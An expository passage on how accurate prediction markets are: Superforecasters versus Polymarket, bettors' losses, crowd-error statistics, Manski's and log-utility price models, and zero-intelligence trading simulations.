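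Some forecasters have beaten the markets. The company Good Judgment sells forecasts by people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, whom it calls Superforecasters. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares their forecasts with Polymarket's for 16 US Senate races, as of the day before the November 2026 election. It gives the Superforecasters a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. These scores assume that the Democrat, Mary Peltola, wins in Alaska, which was still undecided. If the Republican wins, they become 0.108 and 0.130.

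The company has an interest in the result, and 16 races is a small sample. Iowa alone accounts for about two-fifths of the difference between the first pair of scores. The Superforecasters gave the Democrat, who won, a 52% chance there, while Polymarket gave 43%. The races were also not independent. The Superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket about the winning Democrats in Ohio and Michigan too. If a national trend helped Democrats everywhere, one correct judgement about it would have improved the Superforecasters' scores in several states. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim* reports a similar advantage on central bank decisions, with scores of 0.102 for the Superforecasters and 0.126 for Polymarket.

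Decker compared market prices with a wider range of alternatives. The prices consistently beat all of them except sports betting odds, which are also market forecasts. On geopolitics, the markets did better than ViEWS, a system at Uppsala University that forecasts deaths in combat.

Markets with more money in them were not systematically more accurate, but this comparison is hard to interpret because bettors may put more money into questions that are harder to forecast. Decker therefore looked for increases in money that had nothing to do with the question. When Polymarket traders win a bet, they tend to bet much of the money on subjects they already follow. If a trader who usually bets on New York's weather happens to win an even-money bet on an election, some of the winnings go into weather contracts for reasons unrelated to the weather. In the short run, such windfalls changed neither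 prices nor accuracy, as one would expect if other traders quickly offset bets that carry no new information. This result doesn't show whether a market that people expect to be large would attract better research over time.

### Most bettors lose

Bettors' own results are much less impressive. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, puts trading on the year's US elections at $2.7 billion. More than half of the Polymarket accounts that bet on the midterms lost money, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group. CBS News reported in *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* that the top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits, roughly $23 million.

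Those profits were concentrated partly because the betting was concentrated too. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), an August briefing, had already found that 1% of accounts made up 68% of trading volume on the congressional races. Accounts that bet so much more than the rest would collect a large share of the profits even if every winner had just been lucky.

Estimates for Polymarket as a whole are worse. Blockport's *Most Polymarket Traders Lose Money; 0.04% Took $3.7B* cites a 2025 study by Felix Reichenbach and Martin Walther, who estimated that about 70% of users had lost money. The analyst Andrey Sergeenkov examined 2.5 million accounts in April 2026 and found that 84.1% had made no profit. Sergeenkov attributes the difference to how the analyses handle traders splitting one position into several or merging several into one. Ignoring these operations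 can make an account look more profitable than it is. One trader may also have several accounts, so the share of accounts without a profit may differ from the share of traders.

Users' own reports are similar. In a survey of people who bet on platforms such as Kalshi and Polymarket, nearly 8 in 10 said they had lost money (Scripps News, *Nearly 8 in 10 prediction market users say they lost money*, 2026). The Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, calculates that ordinary Kalshi users have lost half a billion dollars since the platform's launch, and finds that professional traders captured most of the profits (*Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars*, 2026). It argues that ordinary users often lose more this way than in traditional gambling.

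### Why losing money is weak evidence of irrationality

Most people can lose even when the odds are accurate and nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a contract has a 20% chance of paying $1 and is correctly priced at 20 cents. Of the people who buy one contract and nothing else, 80% will lose their money. The share of losing accounts therefore depends partly on whether people prefer longshots or favourites.

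The margin adds to the losses, and its effect builds up with the number of bets. Imagine bettors who choose sides by tossing a coin, on events where each side has a 50% chance and the odds are correct except for the margin. If they stake the same amount each time, the share who end up behind is as follows:

| Number of bets | 1.6% margin | 4.5% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 93% |

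Whelan calculated the lower margin for the England match on Betfair, and the higher one comes from risking $11 to win $10. Every bet available to these bettors has the same expected return, so they cannot choose badly, yet their loss rates are in the range that researchers report for Polymarket. Loss rates like these are therefore not enough to conclude that real bettors misjudge the chances.

People who bet for enjoyment may also knowingly accept the margin, which need not cost them much. A person who stakes $20 on each of 50 matches a year at a margin of 4.5% can expect to lose $45. Enjoyment is a weaker excuse for people who bet because they expect to make money. Their mistake is that expectation, and a record of wins and losses does not show who holds it.

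Losses that exceed the margin are more informative. On an exchange, one trader's profit is other traders' loss, so if professionals earn large profits, everyone else must together lose more than the fees. Ordinary users are then accepting worse prices than they would get by choosing sides at random. They may be misjudging the chances, or they may be hearing news later than the professionals. A rational person betting for profit would allow for the possibility that a stranger offering a bet has newer information, as in the no-trade theorem, but someone betting for fun might not.

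The price errors behind such losses can be very small. Le counts 16.8 billion contracts traded on Kalshi by the end of 2025. Half a billion dollars in losses comes to about three cents per contract, and the true average is lower because the institute's loss total also includes trading in 2026. If an ordinary user pays 52 cents for a contract worth 50, the price is wrong by only two percentage points, which a calibration plot might barely show, but the user loses about 4% of the stake on average on each such bet.

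## How individual errors cancel, and what the price averages

Prices can be within a few points of the true probability even when individual bettors are far from it, and the simplest explanation is that their errors cancel. Suppose a horse's true chance of winning is T, and bettor i estimates it at T + b + eᵢ. Here b is a bias that all bettors share, and eᵢ is the bettor's own error, which averages zero over many races and has variance s². With n bettors, the error of the average estimate is b plus the average of the eᵢ. The expected square of this error is b² plus the variance of that average.

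To find the variance, add up the eᵢ, square the sum and divide by n². The squared sum contains n terms of the form eᵢ², each worth s² on average. It also contains n(n − 1) products of two different bettors' errors, each worth r·s² on average, where r is the correlation between any two bettors' errors. So

expected squared error = b² + [n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = b² + r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/n

Only the last term shrinks as the number of bettors grows. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the typical error of the average (the square root of the formula) is as follows:

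| Number of bettors | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.1 | Independent errors and a shared bias of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

A correlation of 0.1 between bettors' errors makes a hundred bettors about as accurate as nine with independent errors, and no crowd of any size can be more accurate than ten such bettors. This matters for efficiency because a large enough error in the odds lets an informed bettor profit despite the margin. Suppose a horse has a 50% chance of winning and the margin is 4.5%. Someone who knows the true chance loses about 1.5% per bet on average if the implied probability is 1.5 points too low, but makes about 6% if it is 5 points too low.

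Within a single race, a correlated error looks just like a shared bias, but it changes from race to race. A false rumour of an injury lowers everyone's estimate of one horse on one day, while a habit of overrating longshots affects every race. Bettors' errors can also become correlated because bettors see other people's opinions whenever they look at the odds. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) cites an experiment by Lorenz and others in which people's estimates became more alike once they could see other people's, and the crowd's performance could suffer.

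Davis-Stober and colleagues derive a more general formula, which allows each person to have a different bias, accuracy and weight in the average. It shows that crowds do best when their members' errors are negatively correlated rather than independent, like those of the two bettors who put a 60% chance at 40% and 80%. A less accurate bettor can therefore be more useful to add than a more accurate one. Suppose a bettor has a typical error of 15 points. Averaging their estimate with that of someone equally accurate, whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with theirs, reduces the typical error to 14.2 points. Averaging it instead with that of someone who has a typical error of 20 points, but whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs, reduces it to 12.5.

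Davis-Stober and colleagues call a crowd wise if its average has a smaller expected squared error than a randomly chosen member. In the simple formula above, a random member's expected squared error is b² + s², which exceeds the crowd's by (1 − r)(1 − 1/n)·s². This difference does not depend on the bias b, so a crowd can be wise in this sense even when its members are so biased that their average is badly wrong.

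### A football crowd with a common error

*Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when individual errors go in the same direction. American football fans bet more than $20,000 over a season against point spreads that the researchers had altered to make favourites worse bets. Raising an accurate spread by 3 points, for example, lowers the favourite's chance of beating it from 50% to about 42%, given the 14-point standard deviation that Stern found. At the usual terms of $11 to win $10, the favourite's backers would lose about 21% of their stakes on average.

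The point spreads in the study had been increased, so a crowd whose errors cancelled would have preferred the underdogs. But the fans predicted favourites 89% of the time, according to a University of Chicago press release, *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010). When the researchers warned them about the increase, they still predicted favourites 83% of the time. The bias grew over the season, even though the fans could see how the games turned out. Simmons and colleagues suggest that people explained their successes and failures in a way that rewarded them for following their intuition.

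In a later Data Colada blog post, *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, Simmons explains that people begin by asking which team will win, so their first impression of which team to bet on ignores the spread. They usually choose the favourite and rarely change their minds.

The fans did much better when the researchers asked how many points one team would win by. Their estimates were not biased towards favourites, and comparing the estimates with the spreads gave better predictions than asking people to choose a side. Whether people err in the same direction therefore depends partly on the question they are asked, and people who bet against a point spread have to choose a side.

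In *Intuition speed as a predictor of choice and confidence*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019) found a similar preference in basketball. They recruited 248 people online who had passed a test on how spreads work, and showed each of them statistics for 11 of 44 past games. The statistics did not identify the teams, so team loyalty cannot explain the choices. Participants picked the favourite against the spread 64.4% of the time. They did so more often in games where people had been quick to name the likely winner, as one would expect if they first answered the easier question of who would win.

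The favourites beat these spreads in 26 of the 44 games, so preferring them was not necessarily a mistake. But participants were no more likely to pick the favourite in the games where it beat the spread.

A majority of participants picked the favourite in 34 of the 44 games (77%), while 64.4% of individual predictions were for the favourite. Majority voting can amplify a shared bias. If each of 101 people independently has a 65% chance of choosing the favourite, the majority will choose it about 99.9% of the time. Shank finds in *NFL Betting Biases, Profitable Strategies, and the Wisdom of the Crowd* that the favourite's share of actual wagers on professional American football rises as more people bet. Popular games may attract more casual bettors, so having more bettors may not cause the lean towards favourites, but it clearly does not remove it.

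Davis-Stober and colleagues reanalysed the football data and found that the crowd's predictions were better than individuals' in every version of the experiment. This is compatible with the original finding, because Davis-Stober and colleagues compared the crowd with its own members, while Simmons and colleagues asked whether the crowd could spot a bad bet. For odds to be efficient, the crowd must be able to spot bad bets, which is harder than predicting better than its members.

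The fans' bets could not move the spreads, so the experiment tested their judgement, not a whole market. Bookmakers set real spreads, which are accurate, as Stern's figures showed. But if ordinary bettors lean this heavily towards favourites, their errors cancelling out cannot explain that accuracy.

### Manski's model of the price

Even when errors cancel in the average belief, the price need not equal that average. Bettors choose a side and a stake, and the price depends on how their beliefs affect both choices. Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005) works out the resulting price for bettors who are risk neutral, have limited budgets and are each too small to affect it.

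Suppose a contract that pays $1 if event A happens costs p, and a contract that pays $1 if it does not happen costs 1 − p. Everyone has the same budget. A bettor who thinks A's chance is higher than p expects to profit from every contract on A, so they spend their whole budget on it. A bettor who thinks the chance is lower spends everything on the opposite contract. The market issues the two contracts in pairs that cost $1 together, so a fraction p of all the money must be on A. Because budgets are equal, this is also the fraction of bettors whose beliefs exceed p. If F(p) is the share of bettors with beliefs below p, then

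p = 1 − F(p)

There is only one such price, because the right-hand side falls as p rises.

If bettors' beliefs about A's chance of winning are spread evenly from 60% to 100%, with a mean of 80%, the share who believe the chance is higher than p is (1 − p)/0.4. Setting this equal to p gives p = 1/1.4, or about 71%. At that price, 71% of the bettors back A and 29% bet against it.

The price cannot stay at 80 cents. Half the bettors think that is too high, and a dollar bet against A would buy five contracts, while a dollar bet on A would buy only 1.25. The bettors against A would therefore try to buy far more contracts than the other half wanted to match, so the price has to fall until enough people switch sides.

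If the mean belief of 80% is correct, a dollar bet on A returns $1.12 on average and a dollar bet against A returns 70 cents. This difference is the favourite-longshot bias. It also appears in Ali's 1977 model of parimutuel betting, which has the same equation for a two-horse race without takeout.

Someone who sees only the price learns surprisingly little about the mean belief. At a price of 50%, half the bettors must have beliefs above 50% and half below. The mean is lowest if the first half are only just above 50% and the rest are certain that A will not happen, which gives 25%. It is highest if the first half are certain that A will happen and the rest are only just below 50%, which gives 75%. In general, the mean lies between p² and 2p − p²:

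| Price | Lowest possible mean belief | Highest possible mean belief |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 90% | 81% | 99% |

Manski also considers bettors who learn from the price. If each bettor moves their belief towards the price but not past it, they still bet their whole budget on the same side, so the price does not change. In the example above, if everyone moves halfway towards 71%, the mean belief falls from 80% to about 76%. The mean belief is now closer to the price, but only because bettors have moved towards the price, which is no more accurate than before.

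*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Manski's paper "something of a red herring". It said that supporters of prediction markets claim prices forecast events well, and that Manski neither disputes this nor offers a better way to combine people's information. This is a fair defence of using the prices, but it does not show that they are accurate because errors cancel, since errors that cancel in the mean belief may not cancel in a price that differs from it.

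### Logarithmic utility and the wealth-weighted mean

In Manski's model, bettors stake their whole budget even if they disagree only slightly with the price. Someone who gives A a 72% chance puts everything into a 71-cent contract on A, just as someone certain of A would. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that risk-averse bettors stake less when their disagreement is small, and that this changes the result.

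The simplest case is logarithmic utility, in which doubling one's wealth is worth the same however much one starts with. Maximising expected logarithmic utility is the same as Kelly betting. Suppose a bettor has wealth y, believes that A's chance is q and buys x contracts at price p. They will have y + x(1 − p) if A happens and y − xp if it does not, so they choose x to maximise

q·log[y + x(1 − p)] + (1 − q)·log[y − xp]

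The best choice is

x = y(q − p) / [p(1 − p)]

where a negative x means betting against A. At a price of 50 cents, a bettor with $100 and a belief of 60% buys 40 contracts for $20. With a belief of 51%, they buy four contracts for $2. A risk-neutral bettor would spend the full $100 in both cases.

Every contract bought must have a seller, so the x values of all bettors add up to zero. The term p(1 − p) is the same for everyone and drops out, leaving

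p = (y₁q₁ + y₂q₂ + … + yₙqₙ) / (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ)

The price is the mean belief, weighted by wealth. If wealth is unrelated to belief, the price is the unweighted mean, so the bettors with beliefs from 60% to 100% now produce a price of 80%. The same rule applies to the earlier pool, where beliefs of 40% and 80% gave an implied probability of 60%.

Weighting by wealth makes cancellation less effective, because a few rich bettors' errors count for more. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that 1% of accounts made up 68% of trading volume on congressional races. Suppose wealth is divided in the same way among 10,000 bettors, equally within the top 1% and equally among the rest. If their errors are independent, they cancel only as well as those of about 216 equally rich bettors. With individual errors of 15 points, the price would typically be wrong by about one point, compared with 0.15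 if all 10,000 were equally rich. The price is still quite accurate, and concentrated wealth does less damage here than a small correlation between errors. Wolfers and Zitzewitz add that the weighting may even help if people with a record of good judgement become richer.

Logarithmic utility is a special assumption, however. *Prediction market prices under risk aversion and heterogeneous beliefs* (2017) proves that if all bettors have the same utility function, it must be logarithmic for the price to equal the mean belief in general. To see how much other preferences matter, economists often use a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for a risk-neutral person, 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for people who dislike risk more. For beliefs spread evenly from 60% to 100%, the prices are approximately:

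| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Price |
|---|---|
| 0 (Manski's model) | 71% |
| 0.5 | 78% |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 80% |
| 2 | 82% |

Gjerstad proves that this pattern holds for most values of the risk-aversion coefficient when beliefs are symmetric around their mean. If the coefficient is below 1, the price lies between the mean belief and 50%. If it is above 1, the price is further from 50% than the mean belief. This happens because cautious people bet heavily only when they disagree strongly with the price, so extreme opinions have more influence.

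The gap between the price and the mean belief is small in most realistic cases. Gjerstad applied coefficients of 0.68 to 0.97, a range economists had estimated from other data, to hump-shaped distributions of beliefs up to 100 points wide. The price was always within 0.8 cents of the mean. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the gap was typically within one percentage point when beliefs covered a range of 10 points. It grew when people disagreed more, and was largest for very likely or very unlikely events. Manski's assumptions consistently produced the largest gaps.

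In the final version of the paper, Manski acknowledged these results and concluded that the price generally depends on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together. His equation is still useful as a limiting case, and researchers have since based simulated markets on it.

### Comparing prices with stated beliefs

Choosing between these models requires data on what people believe, and such data are rare. Wolfers and Zitzewitz began with the 2004 US presidential election. On its eve, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at 55 cents, while polls suggested that 62% of the public thought Bush was more likely to win than John Kerry. These figures are compatible because the 62% includes everyone who thought Bush was the likelier winner, even those who gave him only a 51% chance. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed that bettors' beliefs resembled the public's and calculated the mean belief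 that would fit both figures. It was between 54% and 59% under every assumption they tried about risk aversion and the shape of the distribution. The price was therefore a good guide to the mean belief, but this was an easy test because the models differ least when prices are close to 50%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also had 1.4 million forecasts from Probability Football, a free contest in which an average of 1,320 players per game estimated each team's chance of winning. The scoring rewarded honest estimates. They excluded players who often reported chances of 0% or 100%, then compared the remaining forecasts with prices on the exchange Tradesports. The prices were generally close to the players' mean belief. Where they differed, the prices were further from 50%, the opposite of what Manski's model predicts. A risk-aversion coefficient of about 5 fitted the data best. But the players were not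 necessarily the traders on Tradesports, and survey data on the stock market suggested a coefficient of 1 or 2. Wolfers and Zitzewitz do not consider this a robust way to measure risk aversion.

The contest also shows that a price can be much more accurate than most of the people who might have helped to set it. In 2003, two mock entrants submitted prediction market prices as their forecasts, one using Tradesports and the other a play-money exchange. They came seventh and ninth out of almost 2,000.

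### Whether the mean belief is correct

None of these models proves that the mean belief is correct. Gjerstad calls the logarithmic result encouraging only to the extent that the mean belief is a good predictor, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that bettors are typically well informed. If all bettors have logarithmic utility and overestimate A's chance by five points, the price will be five points too high. In Manski's model, the price shifts by only part of the error. Lowering every belief in the earlier example by five points, to a range of 55% to 95%, lowers the price by about 3.6 points.

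Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest treating each belief as a noisy reading of the true chance. Averaging many readings removes the noise, as the formula at the start of this section shows. But beliefs can also differ because people have different evidence, and then averaging is the wrong way to combine them, even if everyone is rational. In the earlier race with ten private signals, seven bettors give A a 60% chance and three give it 40%, so the mean belief is 54%, far below the 84% that Bayes' rule gives. Each bettor has used their own signal correctly, but all ten beliefs are too low given all the evidence. If seventy of a hundred signals favored A, the mean belief would still be 54%, although A would be almost certain to win.

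Prices too close to 50%, like those Le found for political contracts, could have at least two causes. Bettors may be less cautious than logarithmic utility implies, which would make the price less extreme than their mean belief. Or the price may match their mean belief, but that belief is too moderate because each bettor knows only part of the evidence.

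## What trading rules achieve without intelligent traders

The price formulas in the last section all assume that bettors can work out the best stake for their beliefs. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested how well a market works when programs that post random prices replace human traders. They called these programs zero-intelligence traders.

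The experiment grew out of a course on program trading that Sunder taught after the 1987 stock market crash. Sunder writes in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023) that his students had written their own trading programs and wanted to compete against one of his. He and Gode wrote one whose strategy was a single line of code. A market made up entirely of these programs did so well that Sunder and Gode spent months looking for bugs.

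### Random bids and offers

The programs, six buyers and six sellers, traded in a double auction, in which buyers could post bids and sellers could post offers at any time. A trade took place as soon as a bid reached an offer, at the price of whichever came first, and all other bids and offers were then cancelled. Each buyer had a private value for every unit it could buy, and each seller had a private cost for every unit it could sell.

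In one version, the programs posted random prices up to 200 and often traded at a loss. In the other, they could not trade at a loss, so a buyer with a value of 90 posted a random bid between 0 and 90, and a seller with a cost of 60 posted a random offer between 60 and 200. Business students traded under the same auction rules for comparison.

Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the traders' total gain as a percentage of the largest gain possible. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example with five buyers, who value an item at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers, whose costs are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The total gain is largest when only the three buyers with the highest values and the three sellers with the lowest costs trade, which produces (10 + 8 + 6) − (5 + 3 + 1) = 15. If each buyer instead trades with the seller whose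 cost is 1 below the buyer's value, nobody makes a loss, but the total gain is only 5 and efficiency is 33%. Banning losses is not enough to make a market efficient.

Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, reports the average results:

| Traders | Allocative efficiency |
|---|---|
| Random programs, losses allowed | 78.3% |
| Random programs, losses banned | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

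(Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, puts the first figure at about 90%.)

The programs that could not trade at a loss did well because the auction gives priority to the highest bid and the lowest offer. A buyer with a value of 10 draws its bids from a wider range than a buyer with a value of 2, so its bids are usually higher and it tends to trade first. Sellers with low costs have the same advantage. Once these traders have left, the rest can agree only on a narrower range of prices, and the last trades happen close to the price at which supply equals demand.

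Allocative efficiency concerns who ends up with the goods, which makes it different from the efficiency of odds. Traders in the experiment knew what each unit was worth to them, and there was no event to predict. In a prediction market, high allocative efficiency would mean that the contracts on a candidate end up with the people who rate the candidate's chances highest, which could happen even if all of those people were wrong.

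### Random traders in a prediction market

Othman (2008), in *Zero-Intelligence Agents in Prediction Markets*, extended the experiment to forecasting by replacing private values with beliefs. Each agent draws a belief b about the chance of an event from a common distribution. On each turn, an agent is equally likely to be a buyer or a seller. A buyer posts a random bid between 0 and b for one contract, and a seller posts a random offer between b and 1. The agent ignores the market price and has no memory.

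The average price in such a market can be calculated without a simulation. For any price x, the next trade takes place below x if an offer below x arrives before a bid above x. Once that offer is on the market, nobody can trade at a higher price until it has gone. So

chance that the next trade is below x = A(x) / [A(x) + B(x)]

where A(x) is the chance that a random offer is below x and B(x) is the chance that a random bid is above x. Othman found this formula by studying the results of millions of simulated trades.

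Suppose half the agents believe an event has a 70% chance and half believe it has a 90% chance. The first group's offers are spread evenly between 70 and 100 cents, so a third of them are below 80. The second group's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 90 cents, so only a ninth of them are above 80. Offers below 80 cents therefore arrive three times as often as bids above it, and three-quarters of trades are below 80 cents. The average price is 76.5 cents, although the mean belief is 80%.

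Othman did the calculation for three distributions of beliefs, from narrow to wide:

| Standard deviation of beliefs | Average price if the mean belief is 80% | Average price if the mean belief is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 78.1% | 21.9% |
| 8 points | 76.6% | 23.4% |
| 16 points | 74.2% | 25.8% |

The market therefore has a favourite-longshot bias, which grows as beliefs spread out but stays fairly small. For the widest distribution, Manski's equation gives a price of 72.4% for bettors who maximise their expected profit, which is further from the mean belief than the random agents' price.

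These figures are averages over many trades. In the example with beliefs of 70% and 90%, the prices of individual trades have a standard deviation of about five cents, so the latest price alone is a much noisier forecast than the average.

### Whether the model makes experts unnecessary

Othman compared the model with data that Wolfers and Zitzewitz collected from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange where people bet real money on elections. Likely events were too cheap there as well, and Othman thought the prices closely matched those of the model with the widest spread of beliefs.

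Othman thought real beliefs could hardly be more spread out than that. If they are equally spread out, human reasoning does not affect the price, and if they are less spread out, it makes the price less accurate. Othman also asked why intelligent traders who push prices towards the truth would stop short of it. He concluded that researchers should abandon the marginal trader hypothesis, which attributes accurate prices to a small group of knowledgeable, unbiased traders.

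This conclusion is too strong, mainly because the model assumes that the mean belief equals the true probability. If every agent believed that an event had an 80% chance, every trade would take place at 80 cents, even if the true chance was 30%. The trading rules preserve most of the information in the agents' beliefs but add none. The model therefore can't explain why real bettors' beliefs should be right on average. Experts may be part of the reason, either by doing research that other people rely on or by making trades that move prices other people learn from.

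Ladley describes simulations by Jamal and Sunder that come closer to explaining where beliefs come from. The agents traded at random, but set their price limits by applying rules to uncertain evidence. Some used Bayesian rules and others a biased rule of thumb. Prices could reach the Bayesian prediction in every case without the agents having a trading strategy, though they still needed a way to interpret evidence.

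The match with the Iowa data is also looser than Othman suggests. He describes Iowa contracts priced around 25 cents as virtually never paying off, and those around 75 cents as almost always paying off. In the model with the widest beliefs, contracts with an average price of 25.8 cents pay off 20% of the time, and those with an average price of 74.2 cents pay off 80% of the time. The model reproduces the direction of the error but greatly understates its size. Manski's model predicts the same direction, so the direction alone cannot show whether traders choose their prices at random.

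Intelligent traders might also stop trading before the price is right. The Iowa exchange limited each trader's investment to $500, so a few people could have known that the favourites were too cheap and still been unable to invest enough to correct the prices. Even without a limit, trading costs would make them stop early, as the takeout does at a racetrack.

Othman traces the marginal trader hypothesis to the Iowa exchange's 1988 presidential election market, which paid out according to each candidate's share of the vote. Contracts on Michael Dukakis paid more than 45 cents on the dollar even though he lost. Researchers could compare prices directly with vote shares, so a single election could make the market look impressive. Most modern contracts pay all or nothing, so testing their prices takes many events. Othman argues that by the time researchers had enough data, they had already accepted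 the hypothesis.

The model shows that roughly accurate prices do not prove that experts set them. Evidence for the role of experts has to come from other sources, such as records of who traded and when.

### Is the no-loss rule a kind of intelligence?

In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, first circulated in 2007, Gjerstad and Shachat object that Gode and Sunder's successful programs are not really unintelligent. Gode and Sunder had presented the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. But while a market can stop people from spending money they don't have, it can't stop them from overpaying. If a bettor with $100 thinks a contract is worth 60 cents, no exchange will prevent them from buying it for 90, because that would require knowing what they believe.

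Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the ban is a rule about the traders' behaviour. They call it individual rationality, meaning only that a trader never accepts a deal that would leave them worse off by their own valuation. The programs did much worse without this rule, so the auction alone cannot explain their success.

Othman accepts that the ban is equivalent to individual rationality, but replies that nobody could mistake such limited intelligence for a human being's. He adds that the ban doesn't harm the model, because people also avoid deals that directly lose them money. But Duffy points out that people in auction experiments sometimes bid more than an item is worth to them, even when they know its exact value. Sunder himself now describes the ban as a "quite weak" form of individual rationality. Tubaro similarly says that the programs must improve their own situation but need not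 make the best possible choice.

The two sides therefore largely agree about what the programs do. In a prediction market, the ban requires agents to act consistently on their beliefs, however bad those beliefs are. Someone breaks the rule if they think a team has a 40% chance of winning but pay 60 cents for a contract on it out of loyalty.

Gjerstad and Shachat's other criticism matters more for forecasting. They found that prices in markets of random programs do not really converge. Within a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 for random programs, 1.70 for people who had already traded for several periods, and 1.74 for programs that learned from recent bids and offers. Goods can reach the right people at widely varying prices, so the variation barely reduces allocative efficiency. But in a prediction market the price is the forecast, so even simple learning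 helps a great deal.

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that random traders' average price can also be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetric. Suppose every seller has a cost of 50 and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should push the price down to 50, but random sellers never offer below 50 and usually offer well above it, so the average price is above 50. Cliff and Bruten called Gode and Sunder's results artefacts of the experimental set-up. They proposed slightly smarter programs that adjust their profit targets to recent trading, and these produced prices closer to those of human traders.

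Othman replies that Cliff and Bruten calculated the distribution of prices incorrectly. In one of his examples, their method implies that 25% of trades occur below a price of 0.25, while a simulation of more than ten million trades gave 20%. He argues that the correct distribution is too complicated for anyone to say that Gode and Sunder's set-up was bound to give a price near equilibrium. This answers the charge that the result was built in, but not the objection that the result depends on supply and demand. Othman accepts that random traders' prices can be far from equilibrium, and the example with a cost of 50 does not depend on the disputed method.

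The result also depends on cancelling all waiting bids and offers after every trade, which Gode and Sunder treated as a simplification. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, simulated markets of 200 random traders who never traded at a loss. Average efficiency was 91% when trades cancelled the waiting orders, but only 50% when the orders stayed in place.

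Cancelling unmatched orders after each trade lets traders who posted a poor price post a better one. Without cancellation, each program in these simulations acted only once. Real exchanges usually keep unmatched orders, but people can withdraw theirs and try again, which takes some attention. In *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, the value of learning depended on this rule. Learning greatly increased efficiency when orders stayed in place, but slightly reduced it when every trade cleared them.

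### When the order of arrival matters

Some prediction markets use an automated market maker instead of matching traders with each other. This is a program that is always available to trade. It raises the price of a contract on an event after someone buys one, and lowers it after someone bets against the event.

In *When Do Markets with Simple Agents Fail?*, Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied agents who trade in a prediction market one after another and consider only their current trade. They proved that the price can end up almost anywhere, depending on the order in which the agents arrive.

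In a simplified example, the price starts at 60 cents. Optimists, who give the event an 80% chance, make 100 visits, and pessimists, who give it 40%, also make 100. Each visit moves the price one cent towards the visitor's belief, unless the price already matches it.

| Order of visits | Final price |
|---|---|
| Optimists and pessimists alternate | 60 cents |
| 100 optimists, then 100 pessimists | 40 cents |
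| 100 pessimists, then 100 optimists | 80 cents |
| 90 pessimists, 100 optimists, then 10 pessimists | 70 cents |

The beliefs and the number of visits are the same in every row. When many optimists arrive together, the first 20 or 40 push the price to 80 cents and the rest have no effect, so the price doesn't reflect how many there were. Changing the number of pessimists who come last can produce any whole-cent price between 40 and 80 cents.

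Othman and Sandholm also have a more encouraging result. If agents arrive at random and each trade is small, the price settles at the level that the traditional static model predicts. To see why, suppose that every visitor spends the same small sum s. At a price of p, this buys s/p contracts on the event or s/(1 − p) contracts against it, and the market maker moves its price in proportion to the number of contracts. If F(p) is the share of visitors whose beliefs are below p, upward and downward moves balance when

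[1 − F(p)] / p = F(p) / (1 − p)

This simplifies to p = 1 − F(p), which is Manski's equation. With equal numbers of optimists and pessimists, the price settles around 50 cents. If it rises to 60, a dollar buys 1.67 contracts on the event but 2.5 against it, so the pessimists' trades move the price further than the optimists' and bring it back down. Trades must be small so that a short run of similar visitors has little effect on the price. If each visitor traded until the price equalled their own belief, the price would reflect only the last visitor's belief.

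Random arrival keeps the order in which bettors trade from adding another error, but it does not correct their beliefs. Real bettors may not arrive at random, since a good debate could bring in many of one candidate's supporters on the same evening.

Othman and Sandholm use their results to explain the failure of the Iowa Electronic Markets in 1996. In their account, a market can fail because of the order in which people trade, even if the traders' beliefs contain enough information for a good forecast. This is plausible but hard to confirm from one case, because a shared bias could also have misled the market.

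The Iowa exchange matched traders with each other and had no automated market maker, so the proof does not apply to it directly. In such a double auction, people who disagree with a crowd can leave orders waiting, and the crowd has to buy everything they offer before the price can move past those orders. An alert trader could also profit by betting against a price that had risen only because the optimists came first. The agents in Othman and Sandholm's model never do this, because they trade without regard to why the price has moved.

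## The informed minority that moves the price

The marginal trader hypothesis centres on traders who bet against a price that has drifted for no good reason. Forsythe and colleagues proposed it in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (1992) to explain how the small Iowa exchange had forecast the 1988 presidential vote so well. Only members of the University of Iowa could trade there, and many let their political preferences influence their bets. Forsythe and colleagues argued that the price depended instead on marginal traders, who were free of such biases.

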